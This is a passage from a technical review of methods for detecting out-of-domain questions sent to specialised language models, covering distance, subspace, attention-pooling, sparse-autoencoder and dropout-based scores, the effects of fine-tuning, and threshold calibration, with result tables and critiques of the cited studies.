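In the eye-clinic example, the vector (0, 0) is about 4 from the centre of either cluster, so it has few close neighbours and gets a high score without any labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses this score after scaling every vector to length 1. The method avoids inverting a covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable. The detector has to store and search the examples, but approximate search takes milliseconds even in very large collections.

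Subspace methods use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which in-domain vectors vary most. Let the columns of U be the top few of these directions, each of length 1. The novelty score is the part of the vector that they cannot reproduce, known as the reconstruction error:

$$e(z) = \lVert (z-\mu) - UU^{\top}(z-\mu) \rVert$$

*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that the directions come from in-domain data, so they reproduce in-domain vectors well and tend to reproduce others badly. But the score misses vectors that are far from the data along the directions it keeps. If the eye-clinic detector keeps only the horizontal direction, (0, 3) has an error of 3, while (6, 0) and even (600, 0) have an error of zero. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves that a point can be arbitrarily far from all the data and still have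 no reconstruction error. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) fixes this by combining the error with a Mahalanobis distance inside the subspace.

One-class classifiers learn a boundary around the in-domain examples. A one-class support vector machine separates these examples from the origin with the widest possible margin, usually after a non-linear transformation. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map the examples into as small a sphere as possible, and uses an input's distance from the centre as its novelty score.

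Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, trained one-class support vector machines on last-token states from two models with about 3 billion weights each. The in-domain prompts were about machine learning or AI safety, and one of the out-of-domain prompts asked for a margarita recipe. Several layers separated the two kinds of prompt very well. But Pan trained each machine on only 20 prompts and tested it on only 20, too few to tell whether a layer did well by chance. Pan also set the threshold using labelled off-topic examples, which operators often lack.

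### Keeping the information in individual tokens

All of these scores can fail if pooling has already removed the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain inputs. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts, where each token has a two-number vector. Every in-domain text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Every out-of-domain text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The average of the two vectors is close to (0, 0) in both cases, so no score computed from it can separate them.

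Their method replaces the plain average with attention pooling. It learns a vector w and gives more weight to tokens that point in the same direction as w:

$$\bar{z}_w = \sum_{t} a_t h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top} h_t)}{\sum_{s} \exp(\beta\, w^{\top} h_s)}$$

The number β controls how uneven the weights are. In the two-token example, let w = (1, 1) and β = 1. For an in-domain text, wᵀh is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02 and wᵀz̄_w is about 1.93. For an out-of-domain text, wᵀh is 0 for both tokens, so wᵀz̄_w is 0. Attention pooling thus separates the two texts even though they have the same plain average.

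The full method, AP-OOD, learns many such vectors w₁, …, w_M. For each one, it compares the input's pooled value with the value μ_j obtained by pooling all the in-domain training tokens in the same way, and then adds up the squared differences:

$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left(w_j^{\top}\bar{z}_{w_j} - w_j^{\top}\mu_j\right)^2$$

Training makes this distance small for in-domain texts. An extra term rewards longer vectors w_j, because otherwise setting them all to zero would minimise the distance. With β = 0, every token gets the same weight. If there are also as many vectors w_j as dimensions, the formula becomes a Mahalanobis distance on the plain average.

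Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. The out-of-domain texts were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 other news publications, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. The scores below use hidden states from the part of the model that reads the input. Detection rates are given at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean detection rate | Detection rate, CNN and Daily Mail |
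|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.80 | 39% | 1% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.88 | 60% | 8% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.92 | 72% | 26% |
| AP-OOD | 0.99 | 95% | 87% |

AP-OOD's advantage was greatest on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are near-domain because they are also news. Setting β to 0 reduced the mean detection rate to 41%, so most of the gain came from weighting the tokens.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On an English-to-French translation model, AP-OOD caught 25% of out-of-domain inputs at the same false-alarm rate, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores each caught about 20%. On Pythia-160M, a small language model of the same type as Llama, AP-OOD caught 44% and Mahalanobis caught 24%. The team chose β and the number of vectors using a separate set of outlier texts, which an operator might not have. This tuning probably matters little for the summarisation result, because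 mean AUROC stayed above 0.95 for every β from 0.25 to 2.

### Does a more elaborate score help on larger models?

A better model might make the choice of score less important. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, examined this with 59 pairings of a pretrained model and a task, 51 with images and 8 with text. They left the models unchanged and gave the detectors no labels. For text, they averaged the hidden states over tokens.

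They compared a global score, the Mahalanobis distance from a single overall mean, with a local score from a small diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. In doing so, it learns g(z), the gradient of the log-density of in-domain vectors, which points towards where such vectors are more common. The local score starts from the ratio

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert g(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}, \qquad \kappa(z) = -\operatorname{Tr}\,\nabla g(z)$$

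where κ measures how sharply the density curves around z. If the in-domain vectors followed a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, g(z) would be −z and κ would be d, so T would be the squared length of z divided by d. In high dimensions, nearly all such vectors have a squared length close to d, and therefore a T close to 1. A vector exactly at the mean has T = 0 and is highly unusual, yet the Mahalanobis score treats it as the most typical vector possible. The local detector records which values of T are common in-domain and gives a high novelty score to values that are rare, whether they are high or low.

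The language tests used two tasks. CLINC150 contains requests to a digital assistant, covering 150 intents such as banking queries, plus out-of-domain requests that match none of them. In the SST task, sentences from film reviews are in-domain and texts from other collections are out-of-domain. The AUROCs were:

| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, diffusion | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, diffusion |
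|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two scores becomes negligible as models grow. For text, the evidence is mainly from SST, where the gap fell from 0.175 on the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.002 on the largest. The gap closed because the diffusion score improved, while Mahalanobis had already done slightly better on BERT, an older and much smaller model. On CLINC150, the two scores were nearly equal on every Qwen3 model. The image results support the conclusion more strongly. In a difficult test with similar-looking categories, the average gap fell from 0.093 on the smallest image model to 0.005 on the largest.

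The table gives operators good reason to try Mahalanobis distance first, because the diffusion score was clearly better only for BERT on CLINC150 and requires training an extra network of about 8 million weights. However, the models tested were general ones without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change the hidden states on which both scores depend.

Either score adds little delay. The diffusion score took about 5.4 milliseconds per input on Qwen3-4B with a single NVIDIA 4090 graphics card, and Mahalanobis distance needs less computation. Barkley and colleagues also scored each question word by word as it came in. The scores were unstable for the first few words but became more reliable as the average covered more of the question.

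### Sparse autoencoders

A Mahalanobis score gives no indication of why a question looks unusual. Individual neurons are little help, because a model represents more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a much longer vector f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from it. Training minimises

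$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state. The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises large entries in f, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of f is called a feature. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as financial results or software updates.

Sparse features offer several signs of unfamiliar input. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model on simple stories without typos. Misspelling every word in a story activated nearly 30% more features. Their novelty score combines the autoencoder's reconstruction error with a term that increases when normally rare features are active.

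Chen, Kur and colleagues used sparse features to detect unsafe inputs, learning only from safe examples (*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, 2026). They grouped the safe examples by their features and scored each new input against the nearest group. The better of their two methods had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on all six models, but by less than 0.04 on five of them. The test used unsafe inputs rather than off-topic ones, so it only suggests how the methods would compare at domain detection.

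### Scoring the transitions between layers

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) work directly on domain detection in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and existing sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer. Their score depends on which features follow one another from layer to layer.

For each layer, the method averages the features over all input tokens and removes those that are common in general text. It then records which ten remaining features are strongest, but not how strong each one is.

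The next step uses in-domain examples to estimate how likely feature j is to be active in layer ℓ when feature i is active in the layer before:

$$P_\ell(i \to j) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + \alpha D}$$

Here n_ij is the number of examples in which i and j are both active in this way, n_i is the sum of these counts over all j, and D is the number of features. The small constant α ensures that a pair that never occurred in the examples still has a probability above zero. For a new input x, the novelty of the step into layer ℓ is the average negative log-probability of its 10 × 10 = 100 pairs:

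$$a_\ell(x) = -\,\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i,\,j} \log P_\ell(i \to j)$$

The sum runs over the ten features i active in the previous layer and the ten features j active in layer ℓ. The final score is the average of a_ℓ(x) over the layers.

Suppose feature i was active in 100 in-domain examples. Each example had ten active features in the next layer, so n_i is 1,000. With α = 1 and D = 16,000, a feature j that followed i in 80 of those examples has probability 81/17,000 and adds about 5.3 to the sum. A feature that never followed i has probability 1/17,000 and adds about 9.7. An input with many unfamiliar pairs therefore gets a high score.

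Two of their comparisons support this design. In a simpler version that only checked whether features had appeared in the in-domain data, using pairs of features from neighbouring layers raised mean AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92. In another test, with a different sequence model, mean AUROC on news articles was 0.91 with sparse features and 0.75 with the strongest raw activations.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared the transition score with the likelihood ratio that Zhang and colleagues use, which requires a fine-tuned model as well as the base model. The far-domain tests used newsgroup posts as the in-domain data. The near-domain tests split a single dataset by topic or intent. AGNews contains news articles in four categories. Each category served in turn as the in-domain data, and the table gives the mean of the four AUROCs.

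| Out-of-domain test | Transitions, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far: SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Far: MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| Far: RTE (sentence pairs) | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Far: IMDB (film reviews) | 0.917 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| Near: AGNews | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
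| Near: ROSTD (assistant requests) | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Near: SNIPS (voice commands) | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Near: CLINC150 | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.849 |

The transition score did worse than the likelihood ratio on all the far-domain tests, and the AUROCs understate the difference. When set to catch 95% of the IMDB reviews, the 2B detector also flagged 62% of the in-domain posts, whereas the likelihood ratio flagged fewer than 1%. But the transition score did better on AGNews, in all four categories and with both models. On the other near-domain tests its AUROC was lower, sometimes only slightly.

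Its worst result was on CLINC150. With the 2B model, catching 95% of the out-of-domain requests meant also flagging 83% of the in-domain ones. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the 150 intents being too narrow for the features to distinguish. The in-domain requests also range from mechanical instructions to banking, so they use a wide variety of transitions and leave few that would look unfamiliar. A model specialised in a single field should be less affected by this variety, but it would still have trouble with any outside topic that shares most of its features with the field.

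Moving from 2B to 9B raised the transition score's AUROC on CLINC150 but lowered it on the other three near-domain sets. Shaheen and Mendelson don't report a Mahalanobis baseline. On the same CLINC150 task, Barkley and colleagues got 0.867 from plain Mahalanobis distance on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 0.739 from transitions on the 2B Gemma model. The comparison isn't exact because the models differ, and it remains unclear whether transitions between sparse features detect more than a much simpler score would.

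### Articles with the wrong label

Some of the errors on AGNews may be due to the labels. Shaheen and Mendelson took Business as the in-domain category and looked at the Science/Technology articles with the lowest novelty scores. Most were financial news about technology companies, such as Gateway's quarterly loss and Intel's profits. When they swapped the two categories, the lowest-scoring Business articles were often about technology, including a new Microsoft messaging server and an upgrade to a wireless data network. Despite their labels, these articles were not really out-of-domain, and a detector for business questions arguably should accept a story about Intel's profits.

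Their second piece of evidence, the decoded feature transitions for these articles, is weaker. They found, for example, features for acquisitions followed by features for financial reporting. But they chose the transitions with the lowest probabilities, which raised the novelty score most, so these pairs are an odd explanation for a low score. One decoded transition for the Microsoft article led from software updates to "electron interactions and superconductivity", which suggests that the feature descriptions are not always reliable. They also did not count how many errors came from overlapping labels, so the true detection rate on AGNews could be slightly or substantially better than the measured one.

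### The threshold needs separate data

None of these scores comes with a guarantee about false alarms until developers calibrate it on in-domain examples they did not use to build it. Some published thresholds skip this step. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets a nearest-neighbour threshold from the distances between reference vectors. The detector compares each reference vector with a set that includes it, but compares a new input with a set that does not. Because the two are treated differently, the conformal proof does not apply. The resulting error may be small when the reference set is large.

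For Mahalanobis distance, a threshold set on the same examples used to estimate μ and Σ can be far too low. Those examples always have an average squared distance equal to the number of dimensions, because Σ is their own covariance. Suppose the developers estimate both from 10,000 normally distributed vectors of 4,096 numbers, without shrinkage. The squared distances of those vectors average 4,096, and their 95th percentile is about 4,200. New vectors from the same distribution average about 6,940, because the estimate of Σ fits the original vectors too closely. A threshold of 4,200 would therefore flag almost every in-domain question instead of 5% of them. Held-out calibration examples would also average about 6,940, so a threshold set at their 95th percentile would flag about 5% of in-domain questions.

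## What fine-tuning does to the features a detector relies on

A detector can compute a novelty score from the hidden states of the specialist or of its base model. The choice matters because fine-tuning changes the hidden states. In studies of small models, fine-tuning improved detection of near-domain inputs but weakened detection of far-domain ones. In larger models that generate text, it again improved near-domain detection and mostly did not weaken far-domain detection, though few studies have tested this.

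The early studies used encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which turn a text into vectors but do not generate replies. Researchers fine-tuned them to sort texts into classes, such as topics or intents. The detection rates in this section are at a false-alarm rate of 5% unless stated otherwise.

### The case for fine-tuning first

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021), Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise the 150 intents in CLINC150. They then scored each new request by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest intent's mean. This detected 93% of the out-of-domain requests, with an AUROC of 0.984. The same scoring method detected 72% when applied to an older type of network.

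They explained the result by the geometry of the fine-tuned vectors. The means of the 150 intents were almost at right angles to one another and almost equal in length, and most requests lay close to the mean of their own intent. In-domain vectors therefore varied mainly along about 150 directions. If the detector uses a single overall mean, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over all d directions:

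$$S(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here y_i is the input's offset from the mean along direction i, and λ_i is the in-domain variance along that direction. Beyond the 150th direction, λ_i is tiny, so even the small offsets found in out-of-domain requests add a lot to the score.

Podolskiy and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning consistently improves detection, but their main results cover only fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and BERT. Their one comparison with unmodified RoBERTa is a plot of the terms in this sum, in which only the fine-tuned model separated the two kinds of request. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) also found that further training on in-domain data improved a Mahalanobis detector, in a setting without class labels.

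### The case for the unmodified model

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared out-of-domain detection before and after fine-tuning, with newsgroup posts as the in-domain data and seven other datasets as out-of-domain data. With unmodified RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance caught every out-of-domain text in six of the seven datasets and 99% in the seventh. After standard fine-tuning on the newsgroup topics, it caught between 72% and 91%. With another form of fine-tuning, AUROC on one dataset fell from 0.955 after one pass through the training data to 0.919 after ten.

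The result reversed when they split a single news dataset by topic. Unmodified RoBERTa caught 6% of the articles on held-out topics, while the fine-tuned model caught 53%. The published table gives identical figures for two of the three fine-tuning methods in this test, which may be a copying error, but the third method did about as well.

*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same reversal on different tests. In half of them, the out-of-domain texts belonged to classes the model had not seen in training, and in the other half, the task stayed the same and only the style or source of the text changed. The table shows examples from both papers, all using Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa.

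| In-domain | Out-of-domain | Main difference | Unmodified model | Fine-tuned model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | RTE sentence pairs | Style and subject | 100% | 72% | Uppaal and colleagues |
| Newsgroup posts | CLINC150 requests | Style and subject | 100% | 81% | Uppaal and colleagues |
| Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Length and style | 100% | 9% | Chen and colleagues |
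| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | Style | 56% | 12% | Chen and colleagues |
| News articles | Held-out news topics | Subject | 6% | 53% | Uppaal and colleagues |
| CLINC150 requests | Held-out CLINC150 intents | Intent | 27% | 88% | Chen and colleagues |

These studies mostly don't conflict, because they measured different shifts. CLINC150 appears in the table twice. The unmodified model easily tells CLINC150 requests from newsgroup posts but is poor at telling one CLINC150 intent from another. Podolskiy and colleagues tested only requests to digital assistants, where fine-tuning helps.

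Part of the unmodified model's weakness on near-domain inputs comes from the choice of vector. When Chen and colleagues used the vector of a single special token at the start of the text, the unmodified model caught an average of 29% across their four near-domain tests. When they instead averaged the vectors of all the tokens in the first and last layers, it caught 52%, compared with 66% for the fine-tuned model. The same change lowered the unmodified model's detection of style shifts from 70% to 64%.

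It is also debatable whether a detector should flag a text that differs only in style. Chen and colleagues argue that it should in safety-critical uses, because accuracy tends to drop on such texts. But an eye clinic whose model was trained on exam questions would not want to turn away patients for writing informally. The perfect score on film reviews is also weak evidence. The full reviews average 230 tokens and the single sentences 19, so counting words would work nearly as well.

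### How training moves the vectors

Fine-tuning for classification pulls the classes apart. Uppaal and colleagues measured the separation as angles between vectors. In unmodified RoBERTa, the means of the newsgroup topics were on average 1.5 degrees apart, and a typical post was about 4 degrees from its topic's mean. All the posts formed one tight cluster, and texts from other datasets fell outside it. After one pass of fine-tuning, the topic means were about 91 degrees apart, and a typical post was about 20 degrees from its topic's mean.

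Fine-tuning can make some out-of-domain texts easier to detect and others harder. Before fine-tuning, an article on an unseen news topic lies inside the one big cluster, where no distance score can pick it out. Afterwards, it can land in a gap between topics. A text from a different dataset starts far from everything in-domain, but fine-tuning pushes it towards the known classes, and it also ends up somewhere between them.

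Chen and colleagues propose, as a second cause, that training discards information the task does not need. At intervals during fine-tuning on film-review sentences, they tested how well a simple classifier could predict two general properties from the vectors: the length of a sentence, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As training went on, both became harder to predict and the detection of full-length reviews got worse.

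Mahalanobis distance divides by the in-domain spread, so shrinking a direction weakens detection only if an out-of-domain text's offset from the mean shrinks by a larger factor than that spread. Suppose one direction reflects text length, in-domain texts have a standard deviation of 1 along it, and a long review lies 10 from the mean. The direction then adds 10²/1² = 100 to the review's squared distance. If fine-tuning shrinks the direction tenfold for every text, it adds 1²/0.1², which is still 100. If the review instead ends up 0.2 from the mean while the standard deviation is 0.1, the direction adds only 4. Training on sentiment could easily do this, since it rewards the model for treating long and short positive reviews alike.

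The two measures declined together, but this is only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also tried to preserve the original features. The most effective method trained the new classification layer first and the rest of the model afterwards. It raised detection of style shifts from 19% to 40%, but lowered near-domain detection from 66% to 58%. This supports their explanation, although the unmodified model detected 70% of the style shifts.

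### Larger models that write text

Specialised models such as MentaLLaMA are decoders, which predict the next token, and their developers do not usually train them as classifiers. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison on LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version to write the name of the correct class, and read the last token's hidden state. The table shows detection rates with Mahalanobis distance.

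| In-domain data | Out-of-domain data | Unmodified, 7B | Fine-tuned, 7B | Unmodified, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Other datasets | 100% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | Other datasets | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Half of the banking intents | The other half | 43.2% | 76.9% | 74.5% |
| Half of the travel intents | The other half | 32.0% | 95.5% | 81.8% |

Fine-tuning again greatly improved near-domain detection, but this time it hardly affected far-domain detection. The newsgroup result contrasts with RoBERTa's, and the two are comparable because the out-of-domain datasets largely overlap with those that Uppaal and colleagues used. The film-review result is less informative because Liu and colleagues left out full film reviews when single review sentences were the in-domain data, the pair on which fine-tuned RoBERTa had caught only 9%.

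One likely reason for the difference is the training objective. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA either to write the class name or to classify through an added layer. All their detectors did worse with the added layer, though they compared the two objectives on only one dataset. Writing the class name is closer to the model's original training, so it may preserve more of the model's features. Model size and fine-tuning method could also matter, but the study does not separate their effects.

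Using a larger unmodified model also narrows the near-domain gap. The unmodified 65B model did about as well as the fine-tuned 7B model on banking, though not on travel. This fits the finding by Barkley and colleagues that detection from unmodified models improves with scale.

### LoRA activations as features

Liu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and cheap way to fine-tune. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds two small matrices, A and B. For an input vector x, the layer then computes

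$$W_0 x + B A x$$

Training changes only A and B. The product Ax is a short vector, often 16 or 32 numbers long, that a detector can use as a feature. Developers usually merge BA into W₀ before deployment to speed up the model, so they have to keep a separate copy of A to read Ax.

Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond fine-tuning*, tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on the medical exam questions in MedMCQA. They took 16 numbers from each of two places in each of the 32 layers, joined them into one vector, and averaged it over the tokens. The other detector read the fine-tuned model's last layer, which has 4,096 numbers. The AUROCs with Mahalanobis distance were:

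| Out-of-domain questions | Last layer | LoRA activations |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 0.428 | 0.814 |
| Anatomy | 0.312 | 0.733 |
| College biology | 0.774 | 0.890 |
| Computer science | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Law | 0.999 | 0.994 |

The last-layer detector did worse than chance on clinical knowledge and anatomy questions, which it tended to score as more typical than new questions from MedMCQA itself. It is doubtful that an anatomy question is out-of-domain for a medical exam model, so the test partly measures whether the detector can tell one exam from another.

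The gain may also have little to do with LoRA. The LoRA detector used features from all 32 layers, while the detector it was compared with used only one, so the improvement could come from the earlier layers. Ax is a linear projection of the vector that enters the layer, so it cannot contain any information that the vector lacks. A fairer test would apply a random projection of the same size to every layer of the base model, but Salimbeni and colleagues compared only features of the fine-tuned model.

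In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) followed up with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model also fine-tuned on medical questions. They grouped the LoRA vectors of the training questions into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. They flagged a question as out-of-domain if its vector fell outside every box. To reject fewer in-domain questions, they widened each box on every side by Δ standard deviations of its cluster, and chose Δ so that 95% of in-domain calibration questions fell inside a box. The smallest Δ that brings a question into a box is therefore a novelty score.

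Wu and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning, adding a penalty that keeps the LoRA vectors of a question and its paraphrase close together. With this penalty, the boxes caught 55% of anatomy questions and 91% of nutrition questions, compared with 25% and 35% for Mahalanobis distance on the same model. Without it, the boxes were set to reject 9% of paraphrased medical questions, while Mahalanobis distance rejected 6%. The boxes still caught fewer questions on four of the five outside subjects, and on the fifth, nutrition, they caught 39% against 35%. The penalty barely changed the Mahalanobis results on near-domain subjects. Each subject had only 100 questions and there were few random seeds, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 91% and 35% on nutrition is too large to be sampling error in the questions.

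### Few tests on current models

There are few direct replications from 2025 or 2026. For language models, the 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues still relies on the LLaMA study, the work on LoRA activations and Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio, all from 2023 or 2024. Newer work on hidden states generally tests only unmodified models, as Barkley and colleagues did, or only fine-tuned ones, as Wu and colleagues did.

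*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) studies whether LoRA and similar fine-tuning methods make wrong answers easier to detect. Detectors that used only the model's output improved after fine-tuning, but results were mixed for simple classifiers that used hidden states to separate right answers from wrong ones. The study covers errors rather than unfamiliar topics, so it only suggests that a model may get better at its specialty without its hidden states becoming more informative.

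A larger gap is that nearly all of this evidence comes from models that pick a class or an exam answer. A model like MentaLLaMA learns to write a paragraph justifying its answer, which might preserve more of the base model's general features than learning to choose a label does. This could be tested directly by running the same detector on such a model and on its base model, with both far-domain and near-domain questions.

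### With both models at hand

A team that has both models can combine them. Chen and colleagues did this with a score called GNOME, which puts the two Mahalanobis scores on a common scale and averages them:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_b(x)-m_b}{\sigma_b} + \frac{M_s(x)-m_s}{\sigma_s}\right)$$

M_b is the base model's score and M_s is the specialist's score. The means m and standard deviations σ come from in-domain texts that neither model trained on.

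| Detector, on RoBERTa | Style shifts | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned model | 19% | 66% |
| GNOME | 63% | 64% |

GNOME did slightly worse than the better of the other two models on each kind of shift, but it was the only one of the three that did reasonably well on both. Averaging alone does not explain this, because a combination of five separately fine-tuned models caught 45% overall, compared with 63% for GNOME. As with scores from several layers, the team should calibrate the combined score once, using in-domain examples that were not used to estimate the means and standard deviations.

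The main drawback is having to run a second model on every question. If the specialist uses unmerged LoRA matrices, the team can get the base model's hidden states by leaving out the BAx term, without storing a second set of weights. The team could also run the base model first and let it answer questions that are clearly outside the field.

If the team can run only one model and the specialist is a decoder fine-tuned with LoRA, the LLaMA results support using the specialist's hidden states, because they improved near-domain detection with almost no loss in far-domain detection. If the specialist has a classification layer and the main concern is far-domain input, the base model is the safer choice.

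The base model also has a practical advantage over the specialist because it has not trained on the fine-tuning examples, unless they were in its original training text. The team can therefore calibrate the base model's score on a random part of those examples, even if the developers used all their data to train the specialist. This requires users' questions to resemble the examples.

The base model's hidden states also stay the same when the team retrains the specialist. Salimbeni and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis detector could distinguish the LoRA activations of one version of their model from those of later versions, even after small updates. A detector that uses the specialist's activations therefore needs a new mean, covariance matrix and threshold after every update.

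Before choosing between the two models, the team should test both on near-domain questions from its own service, such as kidney questions for an eye clinic. Published near-domain results vary too much between datasets to predict which model will detect more of these questions.

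## A score from switching off neurons, tested on two medical models

Unlike the detectors described so far, which only read a model's hidden states, Gupta and colleagues' Polysemantic Dropout changes the model. It switches off a few neurons, has the model answer the question again, and gives the question a high novelty score if this small change alters the answer. In tests on EYE-LLaMA and MentaLLaMA, the method reached AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.96. These results are hard to interpret because some of the published figures conflict and the method was not compared with any other kind of detector.

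### Why answers outside the field might break sooner

The hypothesis is that a specialised model stores knowledge of its own field more redundantly than other knowledge. A model can lose some neurons and still give the same answer if other groups of neurons carry the same fact, but its answer changes if the lost neurons were the only ones carrying it.

Gupta and colleagues draw on research into polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated concepts. Their main source is Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, who treat a network as a noisy communication channel. Suppose dropout erases a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers, and C is the amount of information a layer could carry without this noise. With a dense code, which stores nothing twice, every layer loses a further share, so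 the capacity left at the end is about

$$C(1-D)^N$$

With a redundant code, later layers can repair the damage, so the capacity stays at about C(1 − D). For D = 0.1 and ten layers, the redundant code keeps 90% of the capacity, compared with 35% for the dense code.

The theory explains why redundancy would protect an answer, but it doesn't show that language models are redundant. Marshall and Kirchner's evidence for redundancy comes mainly from image models trained with dropout. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model, they found that the variance of the activations fell slowly from one direction to the next, which in their framework indicates a less redundant code. They did not compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

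Polysemantic neurons are not evidence of redundancy either. Gupta and colleagues attribute polysemanticity to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. According to Marshall and Kirchner, however, a superposition code loses information under dropout. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a logic task and found that dropout during training reduced the effective number of features by up to half. They suggest that redundant copies of one feature take up room that other features could have used. A layer crowded with overlapping features may therefore have less redundancy than other layers.

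Uncertainty is a simpler possible explanation for why answers outside the field are fragile. A model that gives two answers nearly equal probability may switch between them after any small disturbance, however it stores its knowledge. Gupta and colleagues did not measure redundancy directly. They also did not run the test on the base model, which would have shown whether fine-tuning makes in-domain answers more robust. The cause of the fragility matters to an operator because a score that mostly reflects uncertainty would also flag difficult in-domain questions.

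### How the method computes the score

1. The specialist answers the question normally.
2. In layer 7, the method lists the 30 neurons with the highest activations at the last token of that answer.
3. It switches off five of them and has the specialist answer again. A second language model judges whether the new answer means the same as the original.
4. If the meaning is the same, the method switches off five more and tries again, up to a total of 30.
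5. If the answer changes when i neurons are off, the layer's novelty score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{i}{N}$$

where N is now the number of neurons in the layer.

6. The method repeats steps 2 to 5 in layers 15 and 22, converts each score into a conformal p-value, and doubles the arithmetic mean of the three.

The fraction i/N is the measured dropout tolerance. It may be higher than the smallest fraction that would have been enough, because the procedure tries only one sequence of neurons, in steps of five. Surprisingly, the sequence runs in ascending order of activation, according to a footnote, so the procedure switches off the least active of the 30 neurons first.

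"Dropout" usually means switching off neurons at random during training. Here the neurons' activations determine which ones are switched off, so results for random-dropout scores, which appear in later comparisons with linear probes, may not apply.

If N is 4,096, the size of a hidden state in the smallest Llama 2, thirty neurons make up 0.7% of a layer, and every score lies between 0.9927 and 0.9988. This narrow range doesn't affect the p-value, which depends only on how the scores rank.

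The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in its main text and GPT-4o-mini in its appendix. A smaller open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, worked about as well, with an AUROC of 0.79 in a test on layer 7 of EYE-LLaMA, compared with 0.77 for the GPT-4o judge. A mental-health service could therefore run the judge on its own machines instead of sending users' messages to another company. DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, handled the medical terms badly.

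The experiment lacks a control in which the specialist answers each question twice with no neurons switched off and the judge compares the two answers. This would show how often the judge reports a change because of random variation in the wording or its own mistake.

### Up to 18 extra answers per question

Six attempts in each of three layers require up to 18 extra generations, or 19 counting the original answer, and up to 18 comparisons by the judge. If the answer changes at the first attempt in every layer, three extra generations are enough. The published pseudocode ends its loop just before the thirtieth neuron, which would reduce the maximum to 15 extra generations, but the text describes switching off all 30 neurons.

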